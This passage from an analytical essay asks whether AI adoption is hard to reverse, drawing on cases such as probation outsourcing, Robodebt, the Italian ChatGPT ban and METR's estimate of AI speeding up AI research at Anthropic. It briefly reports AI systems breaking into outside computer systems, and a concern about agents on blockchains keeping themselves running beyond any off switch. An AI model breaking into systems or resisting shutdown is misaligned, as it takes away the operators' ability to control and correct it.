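Contracts and laws can also make the system hard to remove. The signs are easy to find: the fee for leaving early, the notice period, whether the council can take its data with it, and how many regulations depend on the system.

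Competition is a bigger obstacle for companies than for councils. An insurer that went back to human claims handlers while its rivals kept using AI might have to charge more and lose customers. Researchers could test this by comparing the market share of firms that stop using AI with that of similar firms that don't. Because each firm's choice depends on what the others do, a whole industry could stay with a system that most of its members would rather abandon. A shortage of trained staff can have the same effect on councils. If one council stops employing housing officers, it can later hire some from its neighbours, but if all of them stop, there may be none to hire.

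Finally, the council may no longer be able to tell whether the system works. Officers who see the AI's answer before they check a case may just agree with it. If they catch few of its errors, the council may keep a bad system without knowing it is bad, even if it could easily stop using it. To test the officers' checks, the council could ask them to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer, or plant some errors and count how many they catch.

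Lost staff, altered records and contracts mostly make it harder to end the delegation, as sunk costs do for a single firm, but a council that is determined enough can still do it. Pressure from rivals is more worrying because it can penalise an institution for as long as it makes the decisions itself. So is the loss of any independent check, which can stop the institution from trying to take them back.

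### Probation in England and Wales

Probation officers supervise people who are serving sentences in the community or have been released from prison. Thirty-five self-governing trusts ran the service in England and Wales until 2014. In June of that year, according to the National Audit Office's *Transforming rehabilitation* (2016), the government divided the work between a public National Probation Service, which supervised high-risk offenders, and 21 new community rehabilitation companies. In February 2015, eight mainly private suppliers took over the companies on contracts due to run until 2021–22.

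The contracts soon ran into trouble. The National Audit Office's *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2019), a review by Britain's public spending watchdog, reports that the Ministry of Justice had modelled only a 2 per cent fall in the companies' workload. Two years in, it was between 16 and 48 per cent lower than expected. The companies had forecast a combined profit of £269 million when they bid, but by March 2018 they faced losses of £294 million. The ministry had tied part of the companies' pay to reoffending, although reoffending data take two years to arrive and reoffending also depends on things like housing and jobs.

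Dame Glenys Stacey, the chief inspector of probation, called the Transforming Rehabilitation model "irredeemably flawed" (HM Inspectorate of Probation, *The Transforming Rehabilitation model for probation service is irredeemably flawed*). She said it had proved "well-nigh impossible to reduce probation to a set of contractual requirements" (quoted in UNISON, *Chief inspector’s report ‘final nail in coffin of probation privatisation’*, 2019).

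In July 2018, the ministry announced that it would end the contracts 14 months early. The National Audit Office estimated that changing and then terminating them cost at least £467 million extra, about a fifth of the £2.3 billion the ministry then expected to pay in total. The ministry had first planned for a total of £3.7 billion. It still intended to sign new contracts, but decided in 2019 to take back supervision, and in 2020 to take back unpaid work and rehabilitation programmes as well. The unified public service began in June 2021, about three years after the decision to end the contracts.

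The service has performed worse since then. These figures come from the National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025):

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Performance targets met | 8 of 16 (July 2021 to March 2022) | 7 of 27 (2024–25) |
| Inspected cases with an adequate assessment of the risk of harm | 60% (2018–19) | 28% (2024) |
| Staff with four years' experience or less | 28% (March 2021) | 38% (March 2025) |
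| Community cases with a high or very high risk of harm | 12% (June 2021) | 22% (December 2024) |

The service was short of qualified officers. Stacey had warned of a national shortage in 2019, and in December 2025 the ministry's most senior official told a parliamentary committee that "we did inherit a problem". In March 2025, the service had 5,636 probation officers, 1,479 fewer than its target. Training an officer takes up to 27 months, so even if the service had begun recruiting more in June 2021, the extra officers might not have qualified until the autumn of 2023.

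In 2024, the service also found that it had underestimated how many staff it needed to supervise offenders by about 34 per cent, or 5,400 full-time posts. On that estimate, it had had only about half the staff it needed for this work. Beyond the Vote's *Efficiency and resilience of the Probation Service* (2025), which summarises the committee's hearing, reports that officials had relied on workload data from 2008–09 and discovered only in 2023 how outdated they were. One official explained that the outsourcing and its reversal had taken up the organisation's capacity from 2015 to 2021.

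Outsourcing does not explain the whole decline. The 60 per cent figure dates from when private companies still supervised most offenders, so the later fall cannot simply be damage that was already visible then. The pandemic created backlogs, the caseload became riskier, and the inspectorate changed its methods. The public half of the divided service also had staff shortages, although it met 94 per cent of its targets in 2018, compared with 53 per cent for the companies.

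The case therefore shows that a government can recover control without recovering performance, but it isn't a clean test for hysteresis, because the government set up one national service instead of restoring the 35 local trusts. The service may also still be recovering slowly. In 2025, it expected to have 3,150 fewer staff in 2026–27 than the about 15,000 it needed to supervise offenders. Civil Service World's *Union calls for probation to be taken out of civil service control* shows that people still disagree about who should run probation.

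### How often do local governments bring services back?

American local governments reverse outsourcing quite often. Hefetz and Warner (2007), in *Beyond the Market versus Planning Dichotomy*, compared surveys that the same governments had completed five years apart. Between 1992 and 1997, the governments newly contracted out about 18 per cent of their services and brought about 11 per cent back in house. Between 1997 and 2002, they contracted out about 12 per cent and brought back about 18 per cent. Warner and Hefetz later found that the two rates were roughly equal between 2002 and 2007. Governments that took services back mostly blamed poor quality or disappointing savings.

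These surveys are more informative than a list of successes because they include governments that kept their contracts. The Transnational Institute, which campaigns for public ownership, has counted more than 1,400 cases worldwide since 2000 in which public bodies took back services or created new ones. That count cannot show what share of contracts end this way. However, the surveys may record changes that did not happen, because a different official may have filled in the second form and described the same arrangement differently.

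Many of the services in these surveys are also easy to take back. A town that ends its rubbish collection contract can often hire the contractor's drivers, and other towns still know how to run the service. Some governments contract out only part of a service and keep their own crews for the rest, which gives them a fallback and a way to judge the contractor's prices. The public half of the probation service served a similar purpose.

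### Governments and companies that withdrew automated systems

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, claimed money back from people who had received welfare benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months while unemployed would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The scheme would then treat the benefits as overpaid, and the person would have to prove otherwise.

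Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this method was probably unlawful, but the government stopped relying on it only in November 2019, when it was about to concede a court case. By then it had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 430,000 people. Nothing technical had prevented the government from ending the scheme sooner. Staff could not have taken over the work at the same scale, since they had previously investigated about 20,000 cases a year and the scheme at its height sent out about that many notices a week. But the government could simply stop claiming these debts, whereas an institution that automates something essential, such as paying pensions, has to keep doing it.

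After the pandemic cancelled exams in 2020, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed, and it lowered about 39 per cent of them. Students protested, and the government dropped the model four days after the results came out. It could act so quickly because the regulator had already collected the teachers' grades and could use them instead.

Redden and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Many agencies did so because they had concluded that the system didn't work well enough, while others gave way to lawsuits, protests or press investigations.

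Companies have also reversed some decisions to replace staff with AI. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but the staff union said calls were increasing. In August, the bank apologised, admitted it still needed the roles and offered the workers their jobs back. Because it reversed the decision within weeks, it lost little or no expertise.

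The Swedish payments company Klarna waited longer. In February 2024, it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost, which had lowered quality, and was hiring people again. Klarna kept the assistant, which it later said was doing the work of more than 850 agents, although news reports often describe the change as abandoning AI. It hired human agents for customers who wanted them, and recruiting was easy because many other companies still employed customer service staff.

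### Which reversals are missing?

The known cases are a biased sample. Court cases and public apologies attract reporters, but agencies that want to drop a system and can't rarely do, so reversal looks easier than it is. Agencies also drop failed systems quietly, and leaving out those cases makes reversal look too rare. Without a register of all automated systems, nobody can tell which bias is larger. Redden and colleagues could count cancellations but not the systems that might have been cancelled.

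Most of these institutions also withdrew only one system, while the expertise around it still existed among their own staff, in similar organisations or among the people the system had replaced. None had relied on automation for the length of a career. Fogbank, a warhead material, is a closer guide to what happens when the expertise has gone. Nearly all the people who had made it had retired or left, but a determined government eventually recovered the expertise.

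The pressure to reverse usually came from outside the institution. It came from a court over Robodebt, from students and their parents over exam grades, and from a union over the bank's redundancies. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a future in which people have lost influence over many institutions at once, so that courts, voters and unions can no longer apply such pressure. Past reversals don't rule this out, because in every case the people who objected could still take their complaint to someone with influence over the institution.

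## Does the spread of AI so far show hysteresis?

The spread of AI so far does not show hysteresis, but there has been little opportunity to observe it. AI use has mostly grown, and growth alone cannot show what would happen if AI became expensive or unavailable. The most informative cases are the few in which people lost access to AI, never for more than a few weeks.

### How many firms use AI?

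The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of American firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. At first it asked about use "in producing goods or services", and the share of firms answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use "in any business function" instead. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) gives a share of between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to early May 2026, and by July it was about 22 per cent.

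The rise from 10 to 18 per cent comes from the change in the survey question. An accountancy firm that used AI only to draft emails should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one, even if its use of AI had not changed. Poleg, a writer who charts the survey, therefore plots the answers to the two questions as separate series.

Other surveys give higher figures because they ask different people about different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that the 18 per cent of firms using AI around the end of 2025 accounted for 32 per cent of employment. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals in which about 41 per cent reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. Another survey asked executives at about 6,000 firms about any kind of AI, including older machine learning. According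 to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese news report, it found that 78 per cent of firms in the United States, 71 per cent in Britain, 65 per cent in Germany and 59 per cent in Australia used AI. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only about an hour and a half a week.

### Why fast growth is not evidence of two states

Suppose firms take up AI when they hear about it from a firm that uses it. The share of users, x, then changes according to

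dx/dt = x(1 − x) − qx

The first term is users times non-users, and q is the rate at which users stop using AI. If no firm stops and 1 per cent of firms use AI at the start, the share follows a logistic curve, reaching 7 per cent after two years, 36 per cent after four, 80 per cent after six and 97 per cent after eight. The rise from 7 to 80 per cent in four years is not a tipping point, though it could look like one, because full adoption is the only stable state. Zero use is also an equilibrium, but it is unstable, because a single user is enough to start the growth again.

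Now suppose a firm takes up AI only after hearing about it from two users, so that the first term becomes x²(1 − x). With q = 0.20, use dies out if it starts below 28 per cent and grows to 72 per cent if it starts above that. Growth from 30 per cent is slow at first, then faster, then slow again, so it also looks like an S. The difference appears only when q rises and falls again, for example because AI becomes more expensive for a while:

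| Rate of giving up, q | Users if one contact is enough | Users if it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80% | 72% |
| raised to 0.24 | 76% | 60% |
| raised to 0.30 | 70% | 0% |
| lowered to 0.20 | 80% | 0% |

The Census figures cover only the growth in AI use. They fit a logistic curve reasonably well, in which ln(x/(1 − x)) rises by the same amount each year, where x is the share of firms using AI. It rose by about 0.5 a year on the old question and about 0.4 on the new one, so there is no sign of acceleration. These are rough estimates from two points each, and they assume that every firm will eventually use AI. Joining the two series, however, would make it seem that AI use had risen in a few weeks by as much as it would in about 16 months at the earlier rate.

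Firms have also become better at predicting the spread. TechInformed, reporting on a government working paper, says that in late 2025 over 20 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Runaway growth would be more likely to surprise firms, though they might still predict it.

### Do similar firms settle at different levels?

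Better evidence would come from a natural version of the test for divergence, in which similar firms with the same tools at the same prices settle at different levels of use. The available figures do not show this. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* shows that reported use in August 2026 rose steadily with firm size, from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest, as one would expect if larger firms simply had more uses for AI. The four countries in the executives' survey are also spread fairly evenly between 59 and 78 per cent, although four are too few to reveal two clusters.

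PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 44 per cent of small American businesses use AI often, 30 per cent occasionally and 26 per cent rarely or never, so they do not divide neatly into users and non-users either. Frequent use was about twice as common among businesses with growing revenue as among those with flat revenue, so some businesses may use AI more just because they have more work to do. Adoption is still rising, so nobody can know yet where any of these groups will settle.

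### Firms and workers that stopped

AI use seemed to fall for a time in 2025. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that, on the old Census question, the employment-weighted share using AI had dropped by a percentage point to 11 per cent, with a sharp fall at firms with more than 250 employees. In another survey, the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46 per cent in June to 37 per cent in September. But the survey Allen cites found its strongest growth in the quarter to November, so at least part of the fall may come from how researchers chose or questioned their samples.

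If the fall was real, some users were able to stop. These figures do not follow the same people or firms over time, so they don't show what happened to those users afterwards. Changes can also cancel out. If 3 per cent of firms give up AI while another 3 per cent take it up, the share stays the same.

In the small-business survey, 88 per cent of businesses had used AI at some point and 74 per cent used it at least occasionally, so about one in six of those that had tried it now used it rarely or not at all. These businesses probably never came to rely on AI and gave up little, so their experience is not evidence about firms that have reorganised their work around it.

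Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) summarises a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in which 78 per cent of small businesses using AI said that limiting access to it would slow their growth. This does not by itself show hysteresis, because losing a useful tool hurts a firm whether or not the firm has become worse at working without it.

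### Italy without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023, and access returned four weeks later. Two studies used the ban to measure how much programmers depended on the chatbot. Both compared users in Italy with users in other European countries, using their public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

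Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared programmers' output on four working days before the ChatGPT ban and four after it began. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work such as debugging. Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, but the effect then shrank. They may have been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes before the ban.

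Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users for 16 weeks and found the opposite for beginners. Output in Italy fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban, and by 15.2 per cent among the newest quarter of users. The weekly estimates don't suggest that programmers steadily adapted, since output was down about 8 per cent in the first week, 1 per cent in the third and 7 per cent in the fourth. After the ban ended, output returned to within 1 per cent of its earlier level, with a margin of error of about 5 per cent.

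The studies' findings differ even for the first week. One reason may be that Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a user did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each user did in a week. They also chose different countries for comparison.

Bonabi and colleagues report that the newest users had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned, which they take as a sign of lasting disruption. But they found no statistically significant difference between these users' output before and after the ban, so the remaining gap may be due to chance. Even if the gap is real, these users could still have been recovering slowly.

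Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative evidence that Italians got around the ban by making more use of virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. This would make the effect of losing ChatGPT look smaller than it was. But Bonabi and colleagues got similar results from the first week alone, when they think few people had yet turned to such networks. Programmers could also have switched to GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for completing code, which remained available. Output fell by about 5 per cent in projects using only languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5 per cent in projects using only other languages. Bonabi and colleagues consider these effects similar and conclude that few programmers switched.

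Neither study can show whether relying on ChatGPT had made anyone worse at programming, because neither measured output before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Suppose a programmer completed 100 tasks a month before ChatGPT and 107 with it. If she completed 100 during the ban, she lost only what the tool had added. If she completed 90, she may have lost some skill or needed a few weeks to readjust to working without it.

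Later outages have been too short to reveal much about hysteresis, since people may just wait when a service fails for an afternoon. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) asked knowledge workers to keep diaries about going without such tools. Diaries can record how people cope, but researchers would have to measure people's output over a longer period to find out whether it recovers.

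### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its AI model Claude Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable the model for all customers to comply. Other AI models remained available, and access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

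In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) studied 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during those three days. Most of the work in which they credited Claude moved to Opus 4.8, an older model that scores about 11 points lower on a standard coding test. Their output did not fall. They proposed an average of 4.8 code changes a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. The share of their proposals accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the suspension, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

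Hua suggests that programmers mostly give AI tasks that the older model could already handle. The measure also had little room to improve, because more than 90 per cent of proposals were accepted anyway, and in a sample of about 2,000, the programmers had approved 95 per cent of their own accepted changes. The data do not measure how long the work took or how good it was.

The programmers' use of Fable 5 itself only partly recovered after the government lifted its ban, which at first looks like hysteresis. Among the proposals that credited Claude, 82 per cent named Fable 5 before the suspension, about 1 per cent during it, and 27 per cent in the two weeks after access returned.

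However, other conditions had changed. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that the model returned with a new safety filter, which Anthropic warned might block some legitimate coding tasks. Subscribers could use no more than half of their weekly allowance on it. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that Anthropic also planned to charge for each use from 8 July, then postponed this to 12 July after complaints.

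The 82 per cent was also unusually high, because Hua had selected people who tried the new model in its first three days. A third of the later proposals credited Claude without naming a model, mostly because of one programmer's standard footer. Leaving those out raises the later share from 27 to about 41 per cent. The remaining fall may simply mean that fewer people wanted the model on its new terms.

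### Which questions can the data answer?

Of the five questions for a social system, the data come closest to answering the one about the driver. In Italy and in the Fable 5 case, a government changed access for reasons unrelated to programmers' output. But in the ordinary spread of AI, prices, quality and publicity have changed together, and the adoption surveys do not separate their effects.

If the two states are using AI and not using it, the surveys can measure them. They are less useful for telling reliance from occasional use. On the current Census question, a firm that drafts one email a fortnight with AI counts as a user, and so does a firm that could no longer answer its customers without it.

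None of these figures measures the strength of a reinforcing feedback, whether it works through competitors' choices or through lost skill.

The Italian ban on ChatGPT partly shows what happens when the driver, access to AI, returns to its old value. On average, programmers' output fell when access ended and recovered when it came back, so there was no sign of hysteresis over a few weeks. But the Italian programmers had been able to use ChatGPT for about four months, and the Fable 5 users their model for three days, so neither group had much time to forget how to work without AI.

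## Which claims of an AI tipping point are demonstrated?

Nobody has demonstrated any of the best-known public claims that AI is carrying society past a tipping point. One is a hypothesis without thresholds, and others use the phrase loosely or don't define it. The claim with the most data is that AI is speeding up AI research. It concerns runaway growth, which can happen without two stable states and needs a different test.

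### Silicon Boundaries

Thomä and Caldecott (2026) make the most ambitious claim in *Silicon Boundaries*, from the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group and its partner Theia Finance Labs. They describe thresholds at which the social instability that AI and related technologies contribute to outweighs their benefits. They warn that crossing these thresholds may lead to "irreversible tipping points from which society cannot recover". They list nine categories, including political stability, mental and physical health, social connection and the financial system. The framework is modelled on planetary boundaries, which are limits that environmental scientists have proposed for pressures such as ocean acidification.

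Thomä and Caldecott don't claim to have found any of these thresholds. They write that the definitions are still in preparation, and their diagram has question marks where a comparable climate diagram has 1.5 °C. They also describe a "Goldilocks" scenario in which the benefits of technology outweigh its harms. On a later web page, *Silicon Boundaries*, the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group lists 45 boundaries and says it is now working on usable thresholds for them.

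Under this definition, a Silicon Boundary need not be a tipping point, because harm can overtake benefit gradually. Suppose h hours of AI tutoring a week bring a pupil a benefit of 10h and a harm of h², mostly from lost time with friends. The harm exceeds the benefit above 10 hours a week, but neither changes abruptly there, and a pupil who cuts back from 12 hours to five ends up as well off as one who never exceeded five. Crossing the boundary is a reason to use less AI, but it need not be hard to reverse.

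Of the five questions for a social system, the one about the driver is the easiest to answer. Thomä and Caldecott suggest computing power, screen time and the spread of digital services, though they add that the effects also depend on what people use computing for. In the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's press release *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), Thomä says that good regulation and strong institutions move the thresholds further away, and weak ones bring them closer.

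A tipping-point claim can be sound even if the threshold moves. In the lake model, the position of the fold depends on how fast the lake loses phosphorus, and a researcher who has estimated that rate can calculate where the fold is. Nobody can yet calculate such a threshold for trust or political stability. Thomä contrasts his boundaries with the "relatively clear physical thresholds" of 1.5 and 2 °C, but those are policy targets. The climate comparison therefore makes the method look more settled than it is in either field.

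The evidence on feedback is thinner. Thomä says the boundaries interact and often reinforce each other, which is plausible, but the report gives no estimate of how strongly. Its figures are about how bad the outcomes would be. For example, Thomä cites evidence that loneliness raises the risk of death by 26 per cent, and infers that a tipping point could do as much harm as turning most people into heavy smokers. To show a second stable state, researchers would need evidence that people stay lonely after they go back to using screens less.

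A more concrete item on the list is Thomä and Caldecott's concern about AI agents that run on blockchains or other networks with no single off switch. If such an agent could keep itself running, its release might be irreversible. Engineers could test this by releasing a harmless agent on a closed network and trying to remove it. However, a single agent would be enough to cause the problem, so the problem needn't involve a threshold or a reinforcing feedback.

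### A magazine cover and the singularity

TIME's September 2026 cover story, Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026), has the same phrase in its headline. The story appeared after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, and its standfirst refers to the industry's "growing alarm" and "the struggle to turn warnings into action". Here "tipping point" seems to mean a moment when people begin to take a danger seriously. This is an ordinary use of the phrase, and it would be unfair to judge a headline as a scientific result. Public alarm could in principle have a tipping point, since worried people make their friends worry. The test would be whether concern stayed high after the alarming news stopped.

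Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have gone further and suggested that AI may already have reached the singularity, a point beyond which people can no longer predict or control how technology develops. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that Musk cited as evidence recent events in which AI systems broke into outside computer systems and solved open problems in mathematics. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* adds that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity".

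The claim conflates prediction with control. A stock exchange can suspend trading even though nobody can reliably predict tomorrow's share prices.

Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that bad security caused the break-ins. AI companies had not properly isolated their test systems, a routine precaution at other organisations. This is a good answer to half of Musk's evidence, but it doesn't explain the mathematics or address how fast AI is improving. Crowcroft also pointed out that people have always used tools to make better tools, and he accepted that AI development driven mainly by AI is "slowly arriving".

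The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that none of the executives had defined what they meant. This objection matters most for grading the claim, because without a definition no observation could count against it. Marcus added that people could still shut these systems down, and that greed was the main reason they had not. They probably could, but switching AI off would not necessarily restore a firm to its earlier state if it had dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

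Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage also listed ten tasks, such as writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, that AI should do as well as the best human experts before anyone says it has matched human intelligence. Failing at these tasks is little evidence against runaway improvement, since a system could speed up its own development without being able to write a good film.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, warned against judging by how steep progress looks. If something doubles every year, the latest year always accounts for half of the total, so each year seems decisive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the singularity to the edge of a black hole, which a traveller can cross without noticing. If he is right, nobody, including Musk and Altman, could confidently announce the crossing at the time.

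| Claim | Driver | Two states | Measured feedback | Reversal tested | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can push society past Silicon Boundaries | Amount and kind of computing, with no critical values yet | Stable and unstable societies, with no agreed dividing line | None | No | Hypothesis |
| Some AI agents could become impossible to switch off | Release of such agents | Removable and not removable | None needed | No | Possible irreversibility without tipping |
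| AI is at a tipping point (TIME's headline) | None named | None named | None named | No | Figure of speech |
| The singularity has arrived | None named | Before and after, without an agreed definition | None offered | No | Too vague to test |

The fifth question, whether the observation lasted long enough, doesn't apply to any of these claims because nobody has started observing.

### AI that speeds up AI research

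Suppose better AI helps researchers to improve AI further, so that each unit of progress leads to another g units. Those g units lead to g² more, and so on. The number g is the feedback gain, and the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

as long as g is less than 1. With g = 0.2 the feedback adds a quarter to progress, with g = 0.5 it doubles it, and with g = 0.9 it multiplies it by ten. With g = 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before and the sum has no limit.

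For the free buses, a gain above 1 was the condition for a second stable state. In AI research, a gain above 1 would mean runaway growth until something else stopped it.

The best evidence on the strength of this loop comes from METR, a California non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report's main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

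Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, allowing for other uncertainties, thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

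These figures allow a rough estimate of g. If Anthropic is moving twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, it would be moving 1.2 times as fast without AI. AI therefore multiplies its speed by 2/1.2, or about 1.67, which corresponds to g = 0.4. With the same 80 per cent share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives values of g from about 0.18 to 0.53. All these values are well below 1, though they would be somewhat higher if AI was already helping during the earlier period.

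But this calculation assumes that the feedback is complete, and it may have only just started. With g = 0.5, progress doubles after all the rounds are complete. With g = 1, it doubles after the first round, triples after the second and never levels off. A single measured doubling fits both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure whether the extra gains shrink from one generation of models to the next.

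The gain can also change as AI improves. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Suppose that, without AI, half of a project's time would go to work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half to waiting for training runs. With AI, the whole project then goes 1.85 times as fast. Making the work 24 times as fast would raise this only to 1.92, because nearly all the remaining time is waiting. Waiting would limit the speedup less if AI also found ways to learn more from each training run.

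An earlier dispute concerned how much staff productivity speeds up overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling progress this way would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. The post argues that a gain that large, about fortyfold, would do much more than double progress. METR later found that progress roughly doubled when staff reported a twelvefold gain, which seems to support the post's argument. But METR treated the staff's answers, which came from informal polls, as very weak evidence.

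METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said that it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. The blogger thezvi drew a stronger conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that a naive extrapolation puts AI that builds its own successors less than a year away. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is a reason to take the result seriously.

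The estimate is also open to doubt. It varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes models from other companies (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The index uses tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Growth before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later growth look more impressive.

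Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement.

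The evidence therefore reasonably supports an acceleration at Anthropic, and AI is probably an important cause. It does not establish that the acceleration is self-sustaining or that it shows hysteresis. Researchers could test for hysteresis by having some teams work without AI for a few months. If those teams returned to their earlier speed, the acceleration would be reversible, although the models that AI had helped build would still exist.

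### Should people wait for proof?

The best argument for warning early is that proof of irreversibility always comes too late to be useful. Nobody can show that a society cannot return to an earlier state until it has left that state and enough time has passed to rule out a slow recovery. If the earlier state depends on skills that people build over a career, the wait could last decades. Thomä and Caldecott make a version of this argument when they write that the stakes are too high to "wait and see".

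The time between the first clear sign and the last chance to act may also be short. In Lambiotte's simulations of skill loss, two extra weeks of unusually good AI could determine whether people recovered their skills or remained reliant on AI, and they would have had little evidence of this at the time.

Acting before there is proof can be sensible even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose a hospital group would have to spend £50 million to retrain its doctors if they lost their skills and then had to work without AI. Spending £1 million a year on regular practice without AI is worthwhile if it removes an annual risk of more than 2 per cent, whether or not there is a fold.

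Critics can reply that this reasoning would justify too many precautions. A one-in-50-million chance of losing £50 trillion would justify the same spending, and anyone can imagine a loss that large. The probability needs some evidence, such as a measured feedback or a similar case. Precautions can also do permanent harm. If a hospital delays software that finds early cancers, some patients may die as a result. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group acknowledges that using too little AI has downsides too.

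The argument therefore best supports small precautions that keep options open, such as regular practice or a contract that a council can end. It gives weaker support for stopping a technology altogether, because justifying that would require better estimates of the danger and the benefits lost.

A more practical problem is that the Silicon Boundaries report is vague. A regulator who accepts all of it still doesn't know how much screen time is too much, or which institution to strengthen first. A warning without a threshold or a date also can't be tested against what happens later.

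A warning might also make people give up, though this is largely untested for AI, as it is in climate science. The wording probably matters. Thomä and Caldecott write that the risks are not inevitable and that society can move the boundaries, which gives people much more to do than a chief executive's announcement that the singularity has already arrived.

Companies can also profit from such announcements if customers believe that a product is about to change everything and governments believe that they can't stop it. Crowcroft thinks that Musk and the leading AI companies talk this way to keep up the hype. But people who dismiss such claims can have commercial interests too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes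 that METR's report appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market debut. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies have given it free use of their models. A speaker's interests are a reason to ask for better evidence, but they don't settle whether the claim is true.

### What a well-formed warning would state

Anthropic has provided a partial example. Before its August 2026 risk report, it set an early warning threshold for AI's effect on its research, apparently a doubling of speed. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version of the report said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of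 catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Outsiders could have this argument only because Anthropic had named a quantity and a level in advance. But the answer also depends on how speed is measured, and estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, on both sides of the doubling that Anthropic named. A better warning would have specified the method too. The company chose a doubling as an alarm level, and reaching it would not by itself make the process run away or prevent anyone from slowing it down.

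A warning about a tipping point has to say more. Imagine an online forum where volunteers answer questions about repairing household appliances, and suppose someone is worried about a free AI assistant that answers the same questions. A well-formed warning might go like this:

- The driver is the price of the assistant, which is currently zero.
- The forum now gets 1,000 questions a week, and the other state is one with fewer than 50.
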